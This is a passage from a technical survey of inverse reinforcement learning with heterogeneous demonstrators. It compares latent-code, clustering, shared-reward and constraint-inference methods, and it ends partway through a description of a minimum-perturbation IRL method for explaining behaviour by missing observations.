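The driving test covered overtaking on the left or right and taking a bend in the inside or outside lane. It used 80 unlabelled recordings of 100 frames each. Training used two codes, and each came to produce its own kind of manoeuvre. On the human recordings of overtaking, Q assigned 81.9% of individual moments to the correct side, compared with 50% for chance, 55.4% for an ordinary clustering algorithm and 90.8% for a neural network classifier. On the bends, Q was right almost every time.

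The driver had the same purpose under both codes, to get past the car or round the bend, so a mode here is a way of achieving that purpose. Li and colleagues say a code could represent differences in skill, habit or preferred strategy, or outside factors that the simulation leaves out. They add that even one person might decide differently in the same situation. Their objective cannot separate these causes, and a code that captures an outside factor is standing in for a missing observation.

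### Modes that come from the training

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at the same kind of objective from a different starting point. They assume that the demonstrations come from several experts with different reward functions, and they call the code an intention, i. They want a policy that is varied when nobody knows the intention but settles on one task once the intention is given. That means making H(π(a | s)) large and H(π(a | s, i)) small. After some algebra with Bayes' rule, the policy's training reward is

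log D(s, a) + λ_I log p(i | s, a)

plus a bonus for randomness. In their notation D is the probability that the state and action came from the experts.

Only the second term differs between intentions, and it measures how easily an observer could guess the intention from the action. If someone treats the rewards for different intentions as the reward functions of several experts, the experts differ only in how recognisable they are. The formula also accounts for the flaw that Bighashdel and colleagues found in deep methods, which gave a lower reward to steps that several routes share. With two intentions, p(i | s, a) is one half at a shared step, so its logarithm is −0.69, while at a step that reveals the intention the logarithm is close to zero.

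The extra term prevented modes from disappearing in two tests. In the first, a simulated two-joint robot arm called Reacher learned from a mixture of movements to two targets. Without the term, the arm went to the same target for every intention. In the second, a walking robot learned from a mixture of running forwards, running backwards and jumping, and without the term it only jumped. With the term, both robots learned every behaviour in the mixture. When the arm had four targets, it learned to reach all of them with a four-category code but only two with a continuous code.

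Hausman and colleagues also ran the arm with one target and two codes. The demonstrations all reached the target in one consistent way, and the researchers thinned them out to leave the policy more freedom. The arm learned two routes to the target, one for each code. They attribute this to the intention term, which "encourages different behaviors for different latent intentions". Since the demonstrations had only one mode, finding two modes in a trained policy is weak evidence that the data contained two.

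### Codes inferred by an encoder

Other methods infer the code from the demonstrations. An encoder network maps a recorded trajectory to a code, and the policy has to reproduce the recorded actions given that code. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, combined such an encoder with GAIL and taught simulated bodies a range of gaits that GAIL alone did not capture.

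Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, use a code z with a fixed number of categories and one value for each trajectory. They maximise

E_q[Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | τ) is the encoder's probability for each category. The first part rewards categories that help predict the actions, and the second penalises the encoder for moving away from the fixed distribution p(z). The encoder does much the same job as the E-step in EM but needs no reward function, and the method never has to act in the environment during training.

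The main test again used a robot arm, with 600 trajectories to each of four targets. A single policy without codes succeeded in 33% of trials and nearly always moved toward the same target. The version with codes succeeded in 98%, compared with 100% for a policy trained with the correct labels.

Hsiao and colleagues also tested their method with too few and too many categories. With two categories for cars driving at three speeds, it grouped similar speeds together. With more categories than behaviours, it still found every behaviour but split some of them across the spare categories. This did little harm to imitation, but an analyst who counted the categories would have overestimated the number of behaviours.

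A system that uses the trained policy has to choose a code before it has a trajectory to encode. Hsiao and colleagues therefore assume that the code is statistically independent of the states, so that the system can draw it from p(z). Hausman and colleagues' derivation relies on a similar assumption. The assumption is reasonable if the code stands for a taste unrelated to the situation. It is usually false if the code stands for an unrecorded blood pressure, because age and diagnosis tend to correlate with blood pressure. Even where the record offers no such clues, a random draw does not supply the missing fact. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a system that drew the "treatment A" code for a quarter of patients at random would match the record perfectly, but it would give the wrong treatment to three patients in eight, whereas the doctors gave the wrong treatment to none.

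The learned modes also do not always match the demonstrated ones. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in their own experiments that existing latent-variable methods did not imitate individual modes properly, and they proposed a model without an encoder.

### Modes that are different limits

Two people with the same reward can also behave differently because they respect different limits. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of trucks and cars, which should keep different distances from the vehicle in front. In its model, agents of every type z maximise a known reward, but each type has its own function φ(s, a | z), which gives the probability that action a is permissible in state s.

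Their method learns how often each type visits each state and takes each action there. It then identifies the type from the whole trajectory, much as the E-step does, but uses these frequencies in place of the action probabilities. InfoGAIL judges single moments, which is unreliable when different types often do the same thing. In a test with two types of simulated running robot, each with its own forbidden zone, the policies learned by this method never entered the zones. A variant that identified types the way InfoGAIL does entered them in 25% of runs for one type and 93% for the other. The advantage was smaller in other tests, and with a walking robot the method still broke the limits in about 30% of runs.

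Qiao and colleagues support the identification with a theorem that each policy has its own pattern of visits to states and actions. They also assume that no two types share a policy. The theorem and the assumption allow the method to tell policies apart, but they don't show that the policies differ because of a constraint. A driver who must keep 40 metres back and a driver who prefers to may leave the same record. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why methods in this field usually take the reward as known.

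The survey's opening example is a driver merging onto a highway, where the safe gap depends on weather, speed and congestion. A single careful driver would keep a short gap in slow traffic on a dry day and a long one in fast traffic in the rain. If the dataset leaves out the weather, a method that looks for types of driver could find two in this one driver's behaviour. The driver also knows whether the vehicle is a truck or a car, but the dataset may lack this information. Qiao and colleagues point out that trajectory datasets often omit the type of vehicle or record it badly. They tried the method on real highway data, with following distances of 20 and 40 metres, and describe the results as preliminary.

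Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make the opposite assumption in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They let the tasks differ but keep the safety constraint the same for all of them, since a kitchen robot should not break a plate whichever task it is doing.

### Clustering first, rewards afterwards

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Antonio Mone, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, presents a method called CoMI-IRL. Unlike the methods built on InfoGAIL, it clusters the trajectories before it learns any rewards.

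A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads each trajectory and summarises it as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls some embeddings together and pushes others apart. Each trajectory goes through the network twice, with a different random selection of the network's units switched off each time, which gives two slightly different embeddings z and z′. The loss for a trajectory is

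−log [exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z, z_k)/ρ)]

where sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, ρ is a temperature, and the sum runs over the other embeddings in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions of one trajectory are close together and far from everything else. Further terms do the same for short segments of each trajectory. No part of the loss refers to a reward or a goal. In fact, it pushes apart any two different trajectories, including two with the same goal, and groups form only because the network tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings.

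CoMI-IRL then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the network has disconnected parts, each part is a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm finds densely connected communities, and the method keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change.

Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each mode, with six modes for the two robot arms and three for the other robots. They then took 100 demonstrations from each policy, so none of the demonstrations came from people. The results are averages over five random seeds.

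The main comparison was with *Ess-InfoGAIL*, an extension of InfoGAIL by Fu, Tang and colleagues. It learns how common each mode is instead of assuming all are equally common. It also uses labels for between 0.5% and 2% of the data, because codes found without labels may not match the categories the researchers care about. It still needs a value for K. The table shows how closely each method's clusters match the modes the researchers built in, where 1 is a perfect match.

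| Robot | Modes built in | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Ess-InfoGAIL does best on every robot when K is correct, and the wrong K costs it a lot. When K is too small, trajectories from the modes without a code contaminate the others. A K that is too large lowers the score even for a method that makes no other mistake. The score is normalised mutual information, which is commonly calculated as

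2I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V))

for two groupings U and V. Dividing Hopper's three modes neatly into six equal clusters would score 2 ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 6), or 0.76. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.58, so it must also have mixed the modes together.

However, Mone and colleagues' test of a large K was harsh, because they created the extra categories by duplicating labelled trajectories. The copies presumably carried new labels, so the training data would have put identical trajectories in different categories. Hsiao and colleagues' extra categories had no labels and did much less damage.

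Inferring K, the number of clusters, can be slow or unreliable. Mone and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method that infers it. With full planning, a single round would have taken about 50 hours, compared with two hours for all of CoMI-IRL, and a faster version put all the Reacher trajectories in one cluster. The number of clusters CoMI-IRL finds can depend on the order in which the data arrive. It separated Hopper's three modes perfectly when trained on them all at once, but divided them into more than three clusters when it learned two first and the third later.

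### Twelve clusters for six goals

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, although the researchers had built in six goals. A two-joint arm can usually reach a point with its elbow bent either way, and each goal had two clusters, one for each bend. For one goal, the elbow angle averaged −0.92 radians in one cluster and +1.96 in the other.

This split explains the whole shortfall in the score. Dividing six equal groups exactly in half gives 2 ln 6/(ln 6 + ln 12), or 0.84, which is CoMI-IRL's score. CoMI-IRL therefore separated the goals almost perfectly but split each goal's group in two. Yet both clusters in each pair came from one policy, trained on one reward that depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target, regardless of the elbow's position.

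The two bends may not be different actions in the same situation. This version of Reacher comes from Fu and colleagues, who start each episode with the elbow at a random angle, equally likely to be bent either way. The simplest explanation is that the arm usually finishes with the bend it started with. The starting angle is part of the recorded state, so an ordinary policy with no code could produce both clusters.

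Mone and colleagues see the twelve clusters as a strength. They define a mode by strategy as well as task, and their system lets an operator choose whether the arm reaches with its elbow up or down, which Ess-InfoGAIL did not. This choice is useful for controlling a robot, but the split into twelve clusters made it harder to find out what the demonstrator wanted. Mone and colleagues' own measurements show the size of this harm.

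They compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance, which is zero for a perfect match and ignores differences between rewards that cannot affect the best policy. On Pusher, where the clusters matched the goals, CoMI-IRL's best version had a distance of 0.34, against 0.64 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K. CoMI-IRL did worse on Reacher, where its reward from a single cluster had a distance of 0.71, against 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL. A reward fitted only to elbow-up movements penalises elbow-down ones, although the demonstrator had no objection to them. When the researchers combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value at every point, the distance fell to 0.54. Combining them requires knowing which clusters share a goal, but the movements had been clustered by similarity of behaviour.

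As with Ramponi and colleagues' puddle walkers, a cluster of similar behaviour is not yet a distinct goal.

The six goals in Reacher can be described equally well as six reward functions or as a single reward with a missing observation. In the usual version, the policy observes the target's position, and one reward, closeness to the target, covers every episode. Fu and colleagues created the modes by fixing six targets and removing the target's position from the observations. A high clustering score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence for one description over the other.

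Changing the environment can show whether a code has captured a goal or only a habit. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues made both the reward and the policy depend on the code. They trained on a mixture of related tasks, then inferred the reward for a new task from one demonstration. In a maze, the demonstration went round a wall on the left, which the researchers then moved to the right. A policy that imitated the demonstration got stuck at the wall, while a policy trained on the inferred reward went round it to the target. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, and with the inferred reward it still learned to turn and move in the demonstrated direction on the other two.

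An elbow-up reward would probably do badly on a similar test. If an obstacle blocked the elbow-up approach to the target, that reward would still penalise the elbow-down approach, which the demonstrator would readily have used. Mone and colleagues suggest that pairs of clusters with the same task could share part of what they learn, in line with earlier work that divides each reward into a task part and a strategy part.

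## The view that people share part of a reward and differ in the rest

Dividing a reward into parts is a middle course between one reward for everybody and a separate reward for each group. Each person, group or task i has the reward

r_i(s, a) = r_shared(s, a) + d_i(s, a)

where d_i is the individual part. Two drivers can then disagree about speed and scenery and still have the same objection to hitting another car. Everyone's data help to estimate the shared part, and no one's tastes have to pass for error.

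### Why the split is arbitrary

Adding any function g(s, a) to the shared part of the reward and subtracting it from every individual part leaves each person's total reward unchanged. The predicted behaviour is then also unchanged, so both versions fit any amount of data equally well. The coin collector and the enemy killer from the *Mario* games show how widely the split can vary. Each cell gives the reward for a coin, then for a kill.

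| Split | Shared part | Coin collector's part | Enemy killer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0, 0 | 1.00, −0.81 | −1.00, 1.00 |
| The average shared | 0, 0.095 | 1.00, −0.905 | −1.00, 0.905 |
| The collector's reward shared | 1.00, −0.81 | 0, 0 | −2.00, 1.81 |

The first row is ordinary multi-task IRL. The third treats the collector as the norm and the killer as a deviation from it. A penalty on the squared size of the individual parts selects the second row, because the penalty is always smallest when the shared part is the average of the two rewards. The squares then add up to 3.64, compared with 3.66 when nothing is shared, so by this measure the two players have almost nothing in common.

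As usual with fitted rewards, different totals can explain the same behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a normalisation, an extra condition that singles out one reward. An analyst who fits two people separately and normalises their rewards differently could infer different tastes even if the two people behave identically.

This matters when someone applies the shared part of the reward to a new person or task, which is usually the reason for learning it. A system is unaffected if it only uses the sum of the shared and individual parts, for the same people in the same environment.

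A method therefore has to restrict the part of the reward that differs between people. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) treats each task's reward as a random draw that depends on the demonstrator's baseline reward. Yang et al. (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, penalise differences between the demonstrators' rewards. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the learner already knows the reward for each task, such as parallel parking, and has to infer only the part that the person brings to every task.

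### One task, several strategies

*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), by Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and colleagues, introduced Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD). MSRD assumes that all the demonstrators perform the same task nearly optimally, each with a labeled strategy. The reward for a strategy is a common task reward plus a weighted strategy reward. MSRD builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that recovers a reward from the discriminator, and adds a penalty on the average size of the strategy rewards. The penalty is lower when the task reward represents what the strategies have in common than when each strategy reward repeats it.

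In two simulated tasks, MSRD recovered the task reward more accurately than AIRL did.

The penalty has a weakness because it averages only over the states that the learned policies visit. In a state that only one strategy visits, the split with the lowest penalty moves that strategy's whole reward into the task part, since the move adds no penalty for the other strategies. A preference for a raised elbow could then be treated as part of the task.

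MSRD's successor, FLAIR, handles demonstrations that arrive one at a time without labels. In *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022) first try to reproduce each new demonstration by blending the actions of strategies already learned. If no blend is close enough, they train a new strategy and keep it only if it fits better than the best blend. They also found that MSRD's penalty does not make the strategy rewards distinct, so they added a term that does. With this term, if a demonstration is 30% strategy j, its total reward under j should be lower than that of j's own demonstration by ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

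The comparison used three simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each. MSRD's policies received less reward than those from separate AIRL fits on two of the tasks (−9,895 against −7,418 on a lunar lander, and −74,166 against −30,637 on a walking robot), so learning a common task reward can produce worse policies than fitting rewards separately. FLAIR's policies received the most reward on all three tasks, and its estimated task reward had correlations of 0.95, 0.61 and 0.58 with the true one. The demonstrations were known to share part of a reward, because they came from policies trained on the true task reward plus a bonus for diversity.

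Chen and colleagues acknowledge that early demonstrations bias the task reward if they are too alike. For example, if the first few users of a household robot are all right-handed, the robot could mistake right-handedness for part of the task.

### Common sense across tasks

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) split the reward into a part specific to each task and a common-sense part that all tasks share. A household robot may have to mop the floor or take out the rubbish, but in both cases it should handle delicate objects carefully and close the cupboard doors. They assume the task rewards are simple enough to write down, and learn only the common-sense reward.

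Knowing the task reward is enough in principle to separate the shared part from the rest, but Glazer and colleagues show that it is not enough in practice. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the "common sense" reward was a preference for moving at a certain speed or, in a second version, for actions of a certain size. With demonstrations of a single task, the policy trained alongside the reward behaved correctly. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task, and the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. The learned reward was good enough to correct one policy during training without accurately describing what the demonstrator wanted.

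More varied demonstrations helped, but they had to cover several tasks for the learned reward to work well on new ones. When the demonstrations covered five targets within one task, new policies reached 82–93% of the desired speed on new targets in that task, but only 20–50% on other tasks. When they covered six different tasks, a new policy on a seventh moved at a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for a policy without the learned reward. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88.

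The rule about speed did not depend on the task, but data from five targets were not enough to show this. An analyst with data from only one hospital ward or one kind of journey should expect the same difficulty.

### Shared limits

In a third version, people share constraints. Kim and colleagues also assume that the task rewards are known. They look for behaviour that would have earned the expert more reward but that the expert avoided, and infer that it is forbidden. Their method alternates between finding the best policy for each task under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that those policies break more than the experts do.

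A constraint learned from one task tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. In a simulated maze with ten tasks, such a constraint contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints also failed, but fitting one constraint to all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

Kim and colleagues' condition for exact recovery requires as many suitably different experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have been able to earn more reward by breaking the rule. A grid of 25 cells with five actions would need 125 experts. If the tasks are random draws from a population, far fewer experts are enough to do well on average on new tasks from that population.

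Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a constraint shared by two demonstrators can't always be replaced by a single penalty that explains both, even when their rewards are known. Suppose two drivers may each take a risky short cut at most half the time. The short cut is worth 1 to the first driver and 3 to the second, so both take it exactly half the time. If a penalty replaced the limit, alternating between the two routes would be optimal only if the penalty made them equally good, which requires a penalty of 1 for the first driver and 3 for the second. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the constraint separately for each task.

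Lindner and colleagues do not use the rewards. They define a policy as safe if its expected total cost stays within limits, and they treat any mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe. They prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues object that a system restricted to such mixtures may perform very badly on a new task. The two groups disagree about whether the analyst can trust a list of plausible constraints drawn up in advance.

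### Clustering, preferences and constraints by turns

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2026 by Syed Ihtesham Hussain Shah and colleagues, drops the assumption of known rewards and learns everything from unlabelled trajectories. Its method, MOCI, assumes K types of expert with preference weights w_k and one set C of forbidden states. The probability of a trajectory ξ from type k is

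P(ξ | C, w_k) = exp(w_k · φ(ξ)) / Z(C, w_k)

if ξ avoids every state in C, and zero otherwise. Here φ(ξ) adds up the features along the way, such as steps on grass, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all permitted trajectories.

MOCI starts with no constraints, equal shares and random weights. Each round has three stages:

1. It works out the probability z_ik that trajectory i came from type k, by the same calculation as the E-step in ordinary clustering.
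2. It updates the shares in the usual way, then moves each type's weights in the direction Σ_i z_ik (φ(ξ_i) − E_k[φ]). If trajectories assigned to a type contain more grass than the model predicts, the weight on grass rises.
3. It considers every state that no trajectory visited, and forbids the one whose removal most increases the likelihood of the data. It repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold.

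The third stage can never lower the likelihood. Forbidding an unvisited state removes some trajectories from Z and none from the data, so every recorded trajectory becomes more probable. With one type, if a fifth of the model's trajectories pass through a state, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, per trajectory. If only 2% pass through it, the gain is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the method forbids the first state but not the second. The threshold therefore largely determines whether an unvisited state is treated as forbidden by a rule or as a place nobody happened to go.

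The tests used a small grid with grass, rock, ordinary ground and impassable water. Two simulated experts, one preferring grass and the other rock, each supplied ten trajectories from corner to corner. MOCI identified the water as forbidden and recovered the right preferences, but it also forbade some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. It also gave both types of expert a negative weight on water. Since neither expert entered the water, the trajectories cannot show whether they disliked it or could not cross it, so the split between shared constraint and individual preference is again arbitrary.

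On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. If each cell counts as 0 or 1, MOCI's error is equivalent to fewer than one wrong cell out of 25, and the better earlier method's error to about six.

The natural explanation is that MOCI separates the two preferences, but Shah and colleagues' own comparison over 50 random datasets suggests otherwise:

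| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Correctly forbidden states, out of all it forbade | 86% | 87% |
| Forbidden states it found | 94% | 96% |

With one type, the method is about as accurate as in the headline result. Adding the second type makes each trajectory only about 3% more probable, which raises the log-likelihood by roughly 0.7 over 20 trajectories. Under the Akaike criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by about 1. The second type adds five parameters (four weights and a share), so the rise would have to be about 5. An analyst who did not know that there were two experts would have had little reason to infer a second.

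### When the shared part is really shared

All these methods assume that the common part of the reward is the same for everyone and that each individual part stays fixed for a given strategy, type or task. If an individual part can change between episodes, it can also represent information missing from the dataset. The methods differ in which part of the reward they treat as common and in how they separate it from the individual parts.

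| Method | Shared part | Individual part | What settles the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRD | Task reward | Reward for each labelled strategy | A penalty on the strategy rewards |
| FLAIR | Task reward | Reward for each inferred strategy | The same penalty, and a term that keeps strategies distinct |
| Glazer and colleagues | Common-sense reward | Task reward | Known task rewards |
| Kim and colleagues | Constraint | Task reward | Known task rewards |
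| MOCI | Forbidden states | Preference weights for each inferred type | A threshold for forbidding unvisited states |

The claim that people share part of a reward can be tested only if something restricts the individual parts, because otherwise it fits any behaviour. In the simplest case, two people are claimed to share their whole reward but face different environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, if the environments differ in the right way, either no common reward fits both people or exactly one does, up to a constant.

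Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate whether two people's behaviour determines a reward they share. One person's softmax policy determines their reward except for one unknown number per state, the value of being in that state. If two people share a reward, their rewards must match for every state and action, so 100 states and four actions give 400 equations in 200 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant if the matrix of these equations has rank 199. The remaining 201 equations are conditions that two people with unrelated rewards would almost certainly fail.

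Similar reasoning applies when the task rewards are known. Subtracting each task's reward from the reward implied by the behaviour should leave the same remainder for every task, apart from the usual freedom in the state values. In a single environment with 100 states and four actions, two tasks give 400 equations, one for each state-action pair, in 100 unknowns, one for each state. This assumes that the temperature is known, because otherwise more random behaviour could be mistaken for weaker preferences.

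Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to determine an unrestricted reward if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what anyone does or what else happens. The equations can still show that no common reward fits.

With real data, it is more practical to test whether the shared part transfers. An analyst can learn it from some people or tasks, hold it fixed, and check whether it improves predictions for others whose circumstances differ. Glazer and colleagues' common-sense reward did not transfer when it was learned from one task, but largely did when it was learned from six. If the shared part is a constraint, the informative cases are people who would gain by violating it and still don't. The expert who prefers grass reveals little about water that is nowhere near a good route.

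## The view that one reward is shared and observations are missing

People may also share the entire reward function and act differently only because each knew something the dataset leaves out. This is most plausible when trained professionals make decisions in person and a database keeps only part of what they knew. An emergency doctor, for example, can see how ill a patient looks and ask which medicines the patient takes. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the standard risk score for internal bleeding does not include them, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them either.

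Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested whether doctors use such facts. Their data covered 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at the emergency departments of three hospitals. The risk score uses nine characteristics, including haemoglobin, pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine, swapped the decisions to admit or discharge within each pair, and checked whether the decisions became more or less accurate. If doctors' decisions depended only on the nine characteristics and chance, swaps would raise accuracy about as often as they lowered it.

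Of 1,000 swaps between exactly matched patients, 42 made the doctors' decisions worse and 2 made them better. The other 956 made no difference because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If helping and hurting were equally likely, the probability of a result this favourable to the doctors would be about 6 in 100 billion. The doctors were therefore telling apart patients who looked identical on the nine characteristics, though some of what they noticed may be elsewhere in the hospital's records. Admission can also affect the outcome, and the test does not account for this. Alur and colleagues think this is a smaller problem here because specialists, not the emergency doctors, decide on urgent procedures.

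The study is good evidence that doctors act on facts missing from a list of features, but it does not show whether they act near-optimally, and the shared-reward view usually assumes both. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% went on to have an outcome that justified admission, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and a threshold of 2 would have been right 66% of the time. The doctors did admit 99% of the patients who needed care, compared with 98% and 97% under the two rules, so someone who thinks a missed patient is far worse than an unnecessary admission could defend their caution.

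### Explaining behaviour by circumstances

Long before IRL existed, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued for a similar approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed treating tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They use "price" broadly. For example, someone who listens to more and more good music need not be acquiring a taste for it, because practice makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation and so lowers the effective price of that appreciation. They concede that nobody can prove the thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They object that explanations based on tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on prices are constrained by rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. The same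 objection applies to a missing fact if the analyst can choose it freely for every episode.

One way to limit that freedom is to estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the differences in behavior. Economists and statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, and Benac and colleagues cite three works on it.

Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States raise graduation rates or attract pupils who would have graduated anyway. Among pupils who had attended a Catholic eighth grade, 98% of those who went on to a Catholic high school graduated, compared with 88% of those who went to a public one. To account for the whole effect on graduation, unrecorded differences between the two groups would have to be 3.55 times as strong as recorded ones, such as family background and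 earlier test scores, which the researchers considered highly unlikely. To account for the whole effect on college attendance, they would have to be 1.43 times as strong.

Researchers often add recorded controls to an analysis and are reassured if the estimate hardly moves. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that the estimate may be stable only because the controls explain little. Researchers therefore need to compare the movement with the rise in R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. Suppose that controls lower an estimate from 1.0 to 0.9 and raise R² from 0.10 to 0.20, and that hidden factors of the same kind would raise R² to 0.26. In the simplest version of Oster's method, the hidden factors would lower the estimate by a further 0.06. If R² had started at 0.19, the same movement in the estimate would imply a further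 fall of 0.60. Oster suggests allowing R² to rise to 1.3 times its value with controls, as in this example. About 45% of the non-randomised results in a sample from leading journals meet that standard.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a "robustness value", the weakest association with both treatment and outcome that would let a hidden factor change the conclusion. In an example from the tutorial *sensitivity analysis*, the value is 13.88%, so a hidden factor that explains no more than that share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods for this kind of analysis can mislead when the recorded controls correlate with the omitted factors, as they nearly always would in a hospital.

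In all of this work, the analyst asks how much hidden information would overturn a conclusion. Benac and colleagues instead ask how much would be needed to maintain that the expert acted well.

### The smallest perturbation

Minimum-perturbation IRL (MP-IRL), published in May 2026, deals with facts that nobody recorded for any episode. Earlier work on missing data in IRL, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019), dealt with gaps in otherwise complete trajectories, for example when a vehicle's GPS signal drops out. In that case the analyst knows which values are missing.

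MP-IRL gives each episode n a latent factor z_n, which stands for whatever the expert knew and the dataset lacks. A single reward function r(x, z, a) holds for all episodes, where x is the recorded observation and a is the action. The problem is then to

minimise Σ_n ‖z_n‖, subject to every recorded action a_nt being near-optimal given x_nt and z_n

where ‖z_n‖ is the size of the factor. If every z_n can be zero, the recorded observations are enough to explain the behaviour. The larger the factors have to be, the more information may be missing.

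The problem has no useful answer until the analyst fixes the scale of z. If factors z_n explain the data with the reward r(x, z, a), then factors a thousand times smaller explain the data equally well with the reward r(x, 1000z, a). The analyst could therefore bring the total size of the factors as close to zero as desired without changing any prediction.

Benac and colleagues solve this by prescribing how z enters the reward. In their model the reward has the form

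r(x, z_n, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k z_nka κ(x, μ_k)

Here r̄ is the part of the reward that is the same in every episode. Each κ is a kernel centred on the point μ_k, and its value falls with distance from that point at a rate set by a bandwidth. The coefficient z_nka is the extra reward that action a receives in episode n when the recorded observation is near μ_k, and it may be negative. With K kernels, an episode has K coefficients for every available action. Because the coefficients are now amounts of reward, making them a thousand times smaller would change the predicted behaviour.

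The kernels also limit where the hidden information can matter. If two paths diverge only at one junction, a kernel near that junction can explain the difference and the others can stay at zero. If the analyst does not know in advance where the important decisions are, a standard clustering algorithm places the kernels' centres among the recorded observations, and training can then move them.

### Training in two phases

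The first phase is ordinary IRL. It sets every z_n to zero and trains two neural networks, one for the shared reward r̄ and one, called the critic, for the action values Q. This phase explains as much of the behaviour as possible from the recorded observations.

The second phase freezes the shared reward. It continues to train the critic while fitting the coefficients z_n, and it minimises the sum of four terms:

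−Σ_n Σ_t log π(a_nt | x_nt, z_n) + λ × (Bellman error) + α Σ_n (Σ_k ‖z_nk‖₂ + ‖z_n‖₁) + β × (anchor error)

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions.

The Bellman error is the difference between the critic's value for a recorded action and the value that the reward implies. Without this term, the critic could copy the expert's actions, and the coefficients would be unrelated to the reward.

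The third term penalises large perturbations. ‖z_nk‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients for one kernel, and penalising it tends to set all of a kernel's coefficients to zero together. ‖z_n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients in the episode, and penalising it pushes individual coefficients towards zero. The average of ‖z_n‖₁ over the episodes is the method's measure of potential missingness.

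The anchor error measures how far the new critic has moved from the first-phase critic when z is zero. Keeping this error small stops the new critic from improving on the first phase without using the perturbations, so any improvement should come from the coefficients.

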